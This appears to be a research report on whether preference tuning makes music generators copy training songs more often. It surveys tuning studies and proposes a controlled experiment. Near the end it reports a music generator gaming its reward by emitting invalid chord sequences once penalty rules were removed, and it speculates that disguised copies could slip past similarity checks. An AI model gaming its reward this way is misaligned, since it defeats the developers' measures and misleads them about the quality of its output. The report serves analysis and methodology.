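The text studies mostly count shared words, so they are a poor guide to copying like the re-sung chorus of "Tin Lanterns". After tuning, a music generator could appear to copy less on a test that matches audio tokens, even if a cover matcher found just as many borrowed melodies as before.

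## Has copying been measured before and after preference tuning in a music generator?

Apparently nobody has published a study that counts the copies in a music generator's output both before and after preference tuning. A search of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found none. Its three queries covered copying before and after tuning, novelty and diversity after tuning on a reward, and song generators whose developers report both memorization tests and reinforcement learning. The search was short and left out news, company websites and the full technical reports on several tuned generators, including LeVo, ACE-Step 1.5 and Qwen-Music, so it may have missed a comparison.

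The closest study found for this report concerns a different kind of training. *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition* (2026) adapted a general language model to write and edit music in text notation, without preference tuning, and then measured how much its output overlapped with existing pieces. The model's output exceeded the study's threshold for a likely copy less often than real music held out of training did. Between 16% and 28% of the held-out pieces exceeded that threshold, so a high overlap score alone is poor evidence of copying.

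### What developers report instead

Reports on tuned generators mostly compare scores from automatic judges. In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had music experts rank four candidate songs from StepFun's generator for each of about 2,000 combinations of lyrics and caption. They then tuned the generator with DPO, using the two songs furthest apart in each ranking as a pair. After DPO, the musicality score from SongBench, an automatic judge, rose from 5.64 to 5.75 out of 10. Audiobox's score for content enjoyment rose from 7.63 to 7.71, and a measure of how well songs match their captions rose from 0.416 to 0.447.

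The musicality gain is modest, about a quarter of the gap between the best and worst of the five song generators StepFun compared, and the results have no margins of error. More copying by the tuned model would not necessarily lower any of these scores. For example, a generator that answered every request for a slow ballad with "Tin Lanterns" could score higher on all three.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffRhythm 2*, found larger differences between their song generator and a version without DPO. With DPO, SongEval's musicality score rose from 3.46 to 3.93 and its memorability score from 3.53 to 4.01. SongEval's other scores rose by about as much, so the higher memorability score probably reflects a general improvement, though it could be a sign of borrowed hooks.

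This team had some of the material for a copying test. Half of the 100 lyrics in its test set were real and half generated, and it combined each one with three style prompts. Each version of the model therefore produced 150 songs with real lyrics, which a cover matcher could compare with the original recordings. DPO also cut the error rate in the sung words from 27% to 13%. A model that follows lyrics more closely might be more likely to reproduce the melody it learned with them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

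Some developers tune for accuracy alone. In *Towards Hallucination-Free Music*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used DPO and two reinforcement-learning methods to reduce errors in LeVo's sung lyrics. One error they describe is a song that includes phrases from the recording supplied as a style prompt. Their training therefore discourages copying from the user's recording, but not from the training data.

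Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, tuned MusicGen and ACE-Step using scores from audio-capable language models, which rated each clip against a written list of criteria. The best tuned version of ACE-Step improved its scores on three metrics that were not used as its reward: CLAP, SongEval and Audiobox. Seven listeners made 52 comparisons between clips from this version and the original, and preferred the tuned version in 36 (69%).

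The study's p-value of 0.008 overstates the evidence that listeners preferred it, because the test treats all 52 choices as independent even though the same listeners and captions recur. The study's 95% interval accounts for this repetition and runs from 48% to 89%, which includes an even split.

One criterion for a good melody is "recall after one listen", which an old hook could meet as easily as a new one. Wang and colleagues list originality among the qualities that still lack a well-validated automatic test. In one of their less successful runs, which used a different language model as the judge, ACE-Step's SongEval score rose by 1.2 points from about 2, but its match to the captions fell by about a quarter. They suggest that this judge favored generic polish over what the caption asked for. That preference could make songs more conventional without making them copies.

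### When outputs become more alike

*SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) came closer to a usable experiment because the researchers knew exactly which files their generator had learned from. They trained a small model on piano music, using most of a collection of 216,850 files of written notes. They then converted its output to piano sound and used GRPO to tune the model on Audiobox's enjoyment score.

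Fourteen people from a computer science department rated ten-second excerpts from both versions on a ten-point scale. The original model averaged about 4.1, and the tuned model scored 1.22 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 1.83. It played more notes, paused less and varied its loudness more. Audiobox often scored the tuned model's excerpts as more enjoyable than recordings by pianists such as Keith Jarrett. Jonason and colleagues regard this as a limitation of Audiobox, which evidently doesn't give its highest scores only to existing recordings.

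That version had 200 rounds of tuning with a KL penalty. When the team extended the tuning to 1,000 rounds, and then also removed the penalty, the enjoyment score rose further but the pieces became much more alike. The team showed this by averaging 1,000 outputs on a grid of pitch against time. Varied pieces blur together in such an average, but the heavily tuned models left distinct patterns because many of their outputs had the same notes at the same moments.

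The model could have copied the repeated notes from a training file or produced them without copying, and the grid would look the same either way. Searching the training files for those notes would distinguish the two cases, but the team did not compare the outputs with the files. A model can also converge on trivial output, as Pappu and colleagues found when their code model repeated a single symbol.

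Reinforcement learning also reduced variety in a live accompaniment system, although *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) reports that an additional reward restored that variety.

| Study | Evidence of improvement after tuning | Tested diversity? | Compared outputs with training music? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Automatic scores | No | No |
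| Jiang and colleagues | Automatic scores | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Automatic scores and 7 listeners | No | No |
| Jonason and colleagues | Automatic score and 14 listeners | Yes | No |

Kim and colleagues, who developed TuneJury, compared tuned output with human recordings, but not the ones the generators learned from. They had a small generator produce 900 clips, then trained it further on the 90 with the highest TuneJury scores. At the most aggressive setting, the distance between its output and a set of 706 human tracks rose from 1.76 to 2.43. They also raised the scores of another generator, TangoFlux, by adjusting the random noise from which it starts each clip. The distance between its output and the same tracks fell from 4.26 to 2.05.

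Neither result is good evidence about copying. The distance describes a whole set of clips, so one copy in every hundred would hardly affect it, and a generator could copy songs outside the 706 tracks. The same team also generated up to 32 clips for each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one. For two of the four generators tested, the chosen clips became more varied as the number of candidates grew, so selecting for a high score does not always reduce diversity.

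### An experiment that could answer the question

A direct test needs a generator with a fully known training set, saved immediately before and after preference tuning. Researchers could commission several hundred new songs that exist nowhere else. They would put a quarter of them into the training set once, a quarter 10 times and a quarter 100 times, and leave the rest out. Comparing these groups would show whether tuning increases copying only of the songs that the model has learned best. The songs left out would show how often the tests mistakenly detect copying.

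Both versions would then generate music from two kinds of prompts, with the same settings. Ordinary descriptions, such as "a slow ballad with a breathy singer", would be used to measure copying in everyday use. The original lyrics of the commissioned songs would be used to measure copying when the prompt identifies a song, and are more likely to produce enough copies to study.

The researchers would search the whole training set for matches and count three kinds of copying separately. They would use audio fingerprinting to find reused recordings, and a cover-song matcher and a note comparison like the one in *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* to find copied melodies. They would use a text search to find copied lyrics, excluding any the user had supplied.

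Listeners from outside the team would hear each flagged output next to its closest match, without knowing which version produced it. Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend randomizing the order in listening tests and having several people judge each item. The researchers should also mix in real covers and unrelated pairs to check how reliable the listeners are.

Measuring how many copies the searches miss would be harder. If listeners checked 500 unflagged outputs and found no copies, the true rate among such outputs could still be as high as 0.6%, which may be more than the generator's overall copying rate. Tuning can also make the audio cleaner, and a cleaner copy may be easier to detect. The team should therefore test the searches beforehand on known covers with both good and poor sound.

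The experiment also needs a control model tuned on a random reward, using the same pairs of clips but with a coin flip deciding which clip counts as preferred. Random rewards improved some language models' answers to memorized math problems, so a rise in copying after tuning would not by itself show that listeners' preferences caused it.

Chance can also push a single training run toward one song, so the researchers should repeat both kinds of tuning. With four runs tuned on listeners' choices and four on coin flips, there are 70 ways to divide the eight copying rates between the two groups. Only two of them put the four highest rates in the same group, so chance alone would produce this separation 2.9% of the time. With three runs of each, the figure would be 10%.

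Listeners would not recognize the commissioned songs, because the songs are new. To test the effect of recognition, the team could play half of the songs to the listeners every day for a few weeks before collecting their choices. If copies of those songs became more common than copies of the others, familiarity would be the likely reason. This would work only if the clips used for tuning contained enough copies. At a copying rate of 0.5%, 2,000 random pairs would include only about 20 with a copy, so the tuning prompts should include many of the original lyrics.

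### How many outputs the experiment needs

If $p_1$ is the copying rate before tuning and $p_2$ the rate after it, the number of outputs needed from each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 0.5% to 1%, the formula gives about 4,700 outputs per version, which would be expected to include about 24 copies before tuning and 47 after. If tuning doubled a rate of 0.1%, researchers would need about 23,500 outputs per version.

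Existing studies are much smaller. Wang and colleagues generated two clips for each of 553 test captions, or 1,106 clips from each version of the model. With a sample that size, even a perfect copy detector would have only slightly more than a one in four chance of detecting a rise in the copying rate from 0.5% to 1%.

The formula treats every output as independent. That would be misleading if the researchers generated thousands of tracks from a handful of songs, because tuning might greatly increase the copying of one song and leave the others unchanged. A few outputs from each of several hundred songs would be more informative. The researchers would also need a separate calculation for each kind of prompt and each kind of copying they want to test.

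A small laboratory could run a first version that tested only melodies. Jonason and colleagues' tuning took 50 minutes on a single graphics card, and their generator produces short piano pieces that a computer can compare with the training files note by note. The result would be the first direct measurement of whether tuning on a listener-trained judge changes how often a music generator copies, though it would not cover lyrics or recorded sound.

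### Which results would count for and against the claim

The claim would have strong support if versions tuned on listeners' choices copied more often than both the original generator and the versions tuned on coin flips. The increase should appear for songs in the training set but not for songs left out of it. If the coin-flip versions showed the same increase, tuning itself would be bringing out memorized songs, regardless of what listeners preferred.

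The meaning of any increase in copying after tuning would depend on the kind of prompt and the kind of match. If copying rose only when prompts included an existing song's lyrics, the increase would matter to people who enter such lyrics, but much less to those who ask for a cheerful pop song. If more outputs borrowed melodies but no more of them reused audio, tuning would have made the music more derivative without making the generator reproduce more recordings.

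A lower copying rate after tuning would count against the claim, as would an unchanged rate in a large enough sample. If the researchers found 24 copies among 4,700 outputs both before and after tuning, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of 0.29 percentage points to a rise of 0.29. That would rule out a doubling of the copying rate, but not a 50% increase.

Such a result would apply only to the KL penalty strength used in that experiment, because copying could rise much more under a weaker penalty. The researchers should therefore test several strengths, including one close to what commercial developers use, if any will disclose it.

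## Can a music generator be tuned for approval and still be kept away from copies?

In principle, a developer can tune a music generator for approval and still keep it from copying, either by penalizing similarity to existing songs during tuning or by blocking copies after generation. Both approaches require a test that recognizes a copied melody, and most published methods for keeping tuned music varied don't include one. When researchers steered a music generator away from its training recordings, its output also matched the requested descriptions much less closely.

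### Approval against novelty

A generator can easily produce something unlike any song in its training set by outputting random noise, which nobody wants to listen to, and it may please listeners by copying a hit, which isn't novel. A song is one of the best available compromises if no alternative is both better liked and more novel. Economists call the set of such compromises a Pareto frontier.

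Suppose a reward model gives each song a score $r$ between 0 and 1, and a detector measures its similarity $s$ to the closest training song on the same scale. The developer tunes the generator on

$$r - \lambda s$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily similarity counts. A copy of "Tin Lanterns" has $r = 0.8$ and $s = 0.95$, and an original ballad has $r = 0.6$ and $s = 0.40$. The original scores higher when

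$$0.6 - 0.40\lambda > 0.8 - 0.95\lambda$$

This simplifies to $0.55\lambda > 0.2$, so $\lambda$ has to exceed about 0.36. If noise has zero reward and zero similarity, it always scores zero, and it outscores the original ballad once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.5. The developer therefore needs a $\lambda$ between about 0.36 and 1.5.

A value of 0.36 gives the copy and the original ballad the same score, so the ideal tuned model would copy as often as the reference model. The table shows what happens at higher values if the reference model copies "Tin Lanterns" in 1 of every 176 tracks (0.57%), the KL penalty has a strength of $\beta = 0.1$, and every new song scores the same as the original ballad.

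| $\lambda$ | Copy's score | Original's score | Copying rate after tuning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 4.1% |
| 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.3% |
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.20 | 0.02% |

The KL penalty also helps keep out noise. At $\lambda = 2$, noise would score 0.2 points higher than the original ballad, but tuning would increase its probability relative to the ballad's only about sevenfold. If the reference model almost never produces noise, the tuned model would almost never produce it either.

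Subtracting similarity in this way can miss some good compromises. A song that borrows one phrase from "Tin Lanterns" might have $r = 0.65$ and $s = 0.65$. Neither the copy nor the original is both better liked and more novel than this song, yet it never gets the highest score, because the copy beats it when $\lambda$ is below 0.36 and the original beats it when $\lambda$ is above 0.36. A developer who wanted such songs could instead tune for approval and reject anything with a similarity above a limit such as 0.7.

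### Changes before and during tuning

A generator is more likely to memorize a recording that is repeated in its training set, so developers can remove duplicates. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* describes this as effective for image generators but notes that it requires costly retraining. The paper gives no figure for how removing duplicates affects quality.

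Removing duplicates from the training set targets copying directly, and the benefit should persist after tuning. Under the ideal formula, tuning multiplies the reference model's odds of copying by some factor, so halving those odds before tuning also halves the odds after it. But removing only identical files would leave ten different covers of "Forever Young" in the training set. A cover matcher could find them, but deleting all but one would remove nine performances that the generator could have learned from.

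A stronger KL penalty only keeps the copying rate closer to the reference model's. If listeners prefer copies, no KL penalty can bring the rate below that level, and if they dislike copies, a strong penalty preserves some that tuning would otherwise have removed. A stronger penalty also limits the gain in approval. If the rewards for the reference model's outputs follow a bell curve, doubling the penalty weight $\beta$ halves the rise in the average reward.

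A similarity penalty can bring copying below the reference model's rate. Calculating it requires searching the training set for the closest match to every song the generator makes during tuning. This takes a lot of computing, but it doesn't slow the generator for users because the search happens only during tuning. Developers of the tuned music generators described so far have not reported using such a penalty, so how much it would reduce musical quality is unknown.

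The closest evidence comes from text. When Chen, Brahman and colleagues used DPO to discourage a language model from reciting memorized text, it also nearly stopped supplying famous openings and public-domain poems on request. A music generator trained the same way might not produce a new arrangement of an old carol when a user asks for one.

### When the score improves but the melody stays

A similarity penalty can't prevent copying that its similarity measure misses. Suppose the developer uses CLAP, which is more sensitive to the general kind of sound than to the tune. The generator could replace the muffled piano in "Tin Lanterns" with guitars and the breathy singer with a choir, but keep the hook. If listeners still gave this version 0.75 and its measured similarity fell to 0.40, it would beat the original ballad at every value of $\lambda$, because both would have the same similarity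 and so receive the same penalty.

The generator would then have learned to make cover versions instead of reproducing recordings. That might satisfy the record label, but the songwriter would have the same complaint GEMA had against Suno.

In an experiment at Adobe, improvement on one measure did not carry over to another. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) tuned a music generator to bring its output closer to a collection of human recordings, using the generator's own audio encoder to measure the distance. In repeated comparisons of 40-clip samples, the tuned generator's output was closer to the collection than the original generator's 70.5% of the time. Measured with CLAP, the tuned generator's output was closer to the same type of music only 1% of the time.

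The Adobe team wanted its generator to get closer to existing music, but a penalty for similarity has the same weakness. A developer could reduce the risk by combining a cover matcher with a fingerprint check. They should then test the result with a detector not used in the tuning, and have people listen to the closest matches.

### Steering a song away from its nearest match

Anti-memorization guidance leaves the generator's parameters alone and changes how it makes each clip. At each denoising step of a diffusion model, the software estimates what the finished clip will sound like and finds the training recording with the closest CLAP embedding. If the two are too similar, it adjusts the step in three ways:

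1. It weakens the influence of the user's prompt, in case the prompt is so specific that it fits only one recording.
2. It pushes the clip away from the written description of the closest recording.
3. It pushes the clip directly toward a lower CLAP similarity to that recording.

The method was tested on Stable Audio Open. The test used 60 tracks that seemed especially likely to trigger memorization, chosen from 6,000 of the model's training tracks, which included both music and sound effects. The model generated clips from the descriptions of those 60 tracks, with and without the guidance.

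| Guidance | CLAP similarity to training audio | MERT similarity to training audio | Match to the prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Weaker prompt only | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Away from the closest description only | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Away from the closest recording only | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.14 |

The large drop in CLAP similarity is weak evidence that the method prevents copying, because the guidance directly lowers CLAP similarity. MERT, a network trained on music, provides a more independent check, and MERT similarity dropped much less. That smaller drop is hard to interpret without knowing the typical MERT similarity between unrelated tracks.

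The team also examined one clip more closely. Without guidance, each moment of the clip was most similar to the same moment of a training recording, as expected of a copy. This alignment disappeared with guidance. But the team reported no count of copies before and after, so the study does not show how many the method prevents.

According to the abstract, the guidance does not compromise how well the audio matches the prompt, but the score for that match fell by more than half, a tradeoff acknowledged in the later discussion. The score may exaggerate the loss, since it also comes from CLAP and each prompt was the description of a training track. As a clip becomes less similar to a track by CLAP's measure, it will tend to match the track's description less closely too. Listeners might have noticed less of a difference, but the study had no listening test.

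Three of the four automatic measures of audio quality improved, meaning the guided clips were closer to the 6,000 training tracks as a group. On the fourth, they were slightly further away. The team suggests that unguided clips were repetitive and that the guidance made them more varied.

Some of the downside may be avoidable. The guidance took effect at a similarity threshold between 0.4 and 0.5, well below the unguided average of 0.69, so it probably altered many clips that were not copies. A higher threshold would leave more ordinary clips alone but might miss some real copies.

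A company could add this guidance to a preference-tuned diffusion model without retraining it. But the song would remain in the model's parameters, and anyone who downloaded the model could turn the guidance off.

### Rewards for variety

Other methods try to stop tuning from making a generator's songs too alike. Bai and colleagues designed DRAGON to tune on scores for whole sets of songs as well as for single songs. The generator makes two sets from the same prompts, and the software picks the set that scores higher. For each prompt in turn, it swaps the two sets' songs and keeps the swap if it raises the better set's score. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce the songs in the better set and less likely to produce those in the other.

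One of DRAGON's rewards is the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different songs a set contains. The software makes a table of the similarities between every pair of songs and calculates the table's eigenvalues, scaled so that they add up to 1. If these are $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n$, the score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \log e_i\right)$$

Forty identical songs have a score of 1, and forty completely dissimilar songs have a score of 40. Two songs with a similarity of 0.5 have a score of about 1.75. Forty different songs copied from the training data would also have a high score, so the score rewards variety without discouraging copying.

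Another group of rewards compares the average and spread of the generated songs' embeddings with those of a reference collection. In some of the experiments, that collection was the same 3,600 hours of licensed instrumental music on which Adobe had trained the generator. A generator that returned random training tracks would score almost perfectly, but the reward probably does little to favor any particular recording, because it uses only summary statistics for the whole collection.

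The effect on approval depended on the reference collection. Bai and colleagues tried eight rewards that compared whole sets in this way, and used an automatic judge trained on 2,301 human ratings to compare songs from the tuned and original generators. The judge picked the tuned generator's songs between 41% and 69% of the time. In a listening test with a well-chosen reference collection, people preferred the tuned generator's music about 61% of the time, even though the tuning used no human ratings.

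None of DRAGON's 20 rewards penalizes resemblance to a particular song. The method could probably use such a penalty, because it needs only a score for each song or set of songs, not a formula for how the score changes with the audio. For example, a developer could run software that detects cover songs and favor the set with fewer matches.

An adversarial reward restored variety in a live accompaniment system. The reward comes from a second network trained to tell generated music from existing music. The system, described in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, adds chords while someone plays a melody, without knowing which notes will come next. Reinforcement learning for good harmony had led it to repeat a few safe chords. One musician complained that an earlier system of this kind "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

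The second network, called a discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a chord sequence came from the dataset of human-made songs. The generator receives an extra reward of

$$-\log(1-D)$$

which is 0.69 when $D$ is 0.5 and 2.3 when $D$ is 0.9. Endless repetition is easy to identify as artificial, so it earns little. After an initial period, the team trained the discriminator further only when the generator's average extra reward exceeded 1, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63. Otherwise the discriminator could have improved so quickly that the generator had no useful signal to learn from.

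| System | Share of melody notes that fit the chord | Diversity (Vendi score) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the adversarial reward | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the adversarial reward | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Human-made songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The gain in diversity held up when the team repeated the training from three random starting points. Diversity averaged 20.9 without the adversarial reward and 25.5 with it. The difference in harmony was about the size of the variation between runs, so it is safer to say that the reward did not harm harmony than to say that it improved it. Doubling the weight of the adversarial reward lowered harmony to 0.456 without making the chords more varied. Twelve experienced musicians found the new system quicker to adapt and easier to control than the earlier one.

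The team reports that a KL penalty alone did not prevent the repetition. But the penalty's strength in the experiments was only 0.001, so a much stronger one might have worked better, probably with less improvement in harmony.

This reward does not discourage copying either, and could encourage it. The discriminator would score a chord sequence copied exactly from the dataset as completely authentic. Such copying matters little for chords, since thousands of songs share the same progressions. But in a generator that produces finished songs, the same reward could favor "Tin Lanterns" over a slightly awkward new ballad.

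The accompaniment study also shows a generator exploiting a gap in its reward. When the team removed the rules against invalid output, silence and excessive repetition, the generator learned to earn reward with sequences that broke the required chord format. Restoring only the rule against invalid output brought back usable music. A generator under a similarity penalty might exploit gaps that are harder to notice, because a disguised copy of a melody still sounds like a normal song.

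### Checks on prompts and finished songs

Companies can also leave the tuning as it is and try to stop copies from reaching the user. Suno blocks direct requests for songs that imitate a known artist or song, according to Axios. In *Introducing v6*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), mentions safeguards that screen uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorized use. The trade blog AI Musicpreneur quotes chief product officer Jack Brody as saying that Suno does not use artist names as a category of training metadata.

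All three measures concern what goes into the model. A lyric filter could have blocked GEMA's prompts, which contained the words of famous songs. It would be less effective against nonsense lyrics with the same sounds, and it would not stop the model from producing a copy when a user asks for a slow ballad. Leaving out artist names makes it harder to request an imitation by name, but lyrics can still point to an artist or a song.

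Suno has also committed to audio fingerprinting and watermarking, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026). A watermark lets a streaming service recognize that a track came from Suno but doesn't help determine whether the track copies something. A fingerprint can also identify a Suno track after its release, or it can be used to check a new track against a database of existing recordings. Only this check tests for copying, and the article does not specify whether Suno applies it to every output.

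Fingerprinting would probably have missed the new performances in the Munich case, so Suno would also need to compare melodies. In the MixAudio audit, the best cover matcher flagged 29 of the 32 confirmed copies. If a filter caught the same share of copied melodies, a generator that copied a song in 1 of every 176 tracks would deliver a copy in about 1 of every 1,900 tracks. The audit did not test re-sung tunes, so the real rate could be much higher.

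False alarms would outnumber copies in ordinary use. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 tracks are copies, and the filter catches 91 of them but also flags 1% of the original tracks. It would then block about 999 original tracks, or 11 for every copy it catches. This is acceptable if the service can generate a replacement. The filter doesn't change the other 99% of original tracks, whereas a similarity penalty can alter everything the generator makes.

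If a company tunes on users' choices, filtering tracks before users hear them would also keep detected copies out of the preference data, since users can't reward a copy they never receive. Copies the filter misses could still enter the data, and if listeners liked them, repeated tuning might gradually favor the kinds of copies the filter can't detect.

Brody told Music Business Worldwide that anything generated with Suno "is considered an original creation". He was answering a question about whether licensing partners have a claim on users' tracks, so he was describing ownership, not the result of a similarity test. Suno's terms of service, however, do not guarantee that an output will qualify for copyright.

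### A polished model and a wilder one

Suno's paying subscribers can choose between v6 and the less predictable, more varied v6-wild. Shulman describes v6 as reliable and precise, consistently producing "polished music across every genre and style". In Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*, Brody says musicians and producers are often "not looking for the single best output" but for something that helps them think more expansively.

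The choice suggests that Suno sees demand for more than one balance between polish and surprise. That makes sense, because a reward trained on many people's choices reflects average taste, but a producer looking for ideas may be willing to discard nine strange tracks to find one good one. Offering two models lets Suno serve such users without making the main model less dependable for everyone else.

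Suno could have produced v6-wild with lighter preference tuning, but it could also have used different training data or made the model's choices more random, so v6-wild does not show that preference tuning made v6 predictable. Brody declined to give Engadget specifics about how the models work.

The choice also doesn't show that v6-wild copies less. Suno's *What's new in v6?* promises "results that push further from the prompt", but these are not necessarily further from existing songs. If a user asked for a slow ballad and got the hook of "Tin Lanterns" over a drum machine, the result would be unexpected but still derivative. In the test of anti-memorization guidance, weakening the prompt's influence had no effect on similarity to the training recordings. Suno's *Current Models* recommends v6-wild to users who want something "completely new", but gives no measurements to support this.

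If v6-wild does make more random choices, it may produce fewer exact copies, because an exact copy requires picking the memorized token every time. Five seconds of music takes 1,000 of MusicGen's tokens. A generator that picks the memorized token 99.9% of the time will reproduce all 1,000 in about 37% of attempts, but at 99% that falls to about 0.004%. A few wrong tokens may be inaudible, though, and a melody can remain recognizable with many more wrong tokens than an exact recording can.

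Outsiders could compare how often two models copy particular songs by entering the same lyrics into each model hundreds of times and searching the outputs with a tool that detects cover versions. But they could not tell from this test whether preference tuning caused any difference.
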